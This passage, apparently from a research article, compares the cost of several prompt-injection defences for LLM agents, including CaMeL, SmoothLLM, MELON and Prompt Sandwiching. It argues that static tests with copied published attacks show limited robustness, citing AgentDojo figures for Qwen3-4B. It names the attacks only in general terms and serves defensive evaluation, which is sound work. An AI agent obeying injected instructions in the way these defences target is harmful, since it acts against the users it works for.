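A reminder adds only a few tokens, while SmoothLLM generates ten responses per prompt and MELON runs the agent twice. CaMeL controls an agent's actions from outside the model. According to figures cited by Narisetty and colleagues, it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent, and completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for the undefended agent.

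### What a static test can support

Many attackers copy a published prompt, and a defence that stops them can be worth having. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks as one part of a larger defence. Static tests are also easy to run and repeat, and they let researchers compare defences on the same inputs. If a defence fails a static test, researchers do not need an adaptive test to show that it is weak, because an attacker can use the same prompts.

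A claim based on a static test should name the attacks, the model and the baseline. For example, on 420 AgentDojo cases with published attacks, Prompt Sandwiching lowered Qwen3-4B's average attack success rate from 33.3% to 17.1%, while the share of clean tasks completed fell from 61.9% to 60.8%. This result supports using Prompt Sandwiching against attackers who copy those attacks, but it does not show that the defence prevents prompt injection or how often attacks would succeed once attackers know about it.
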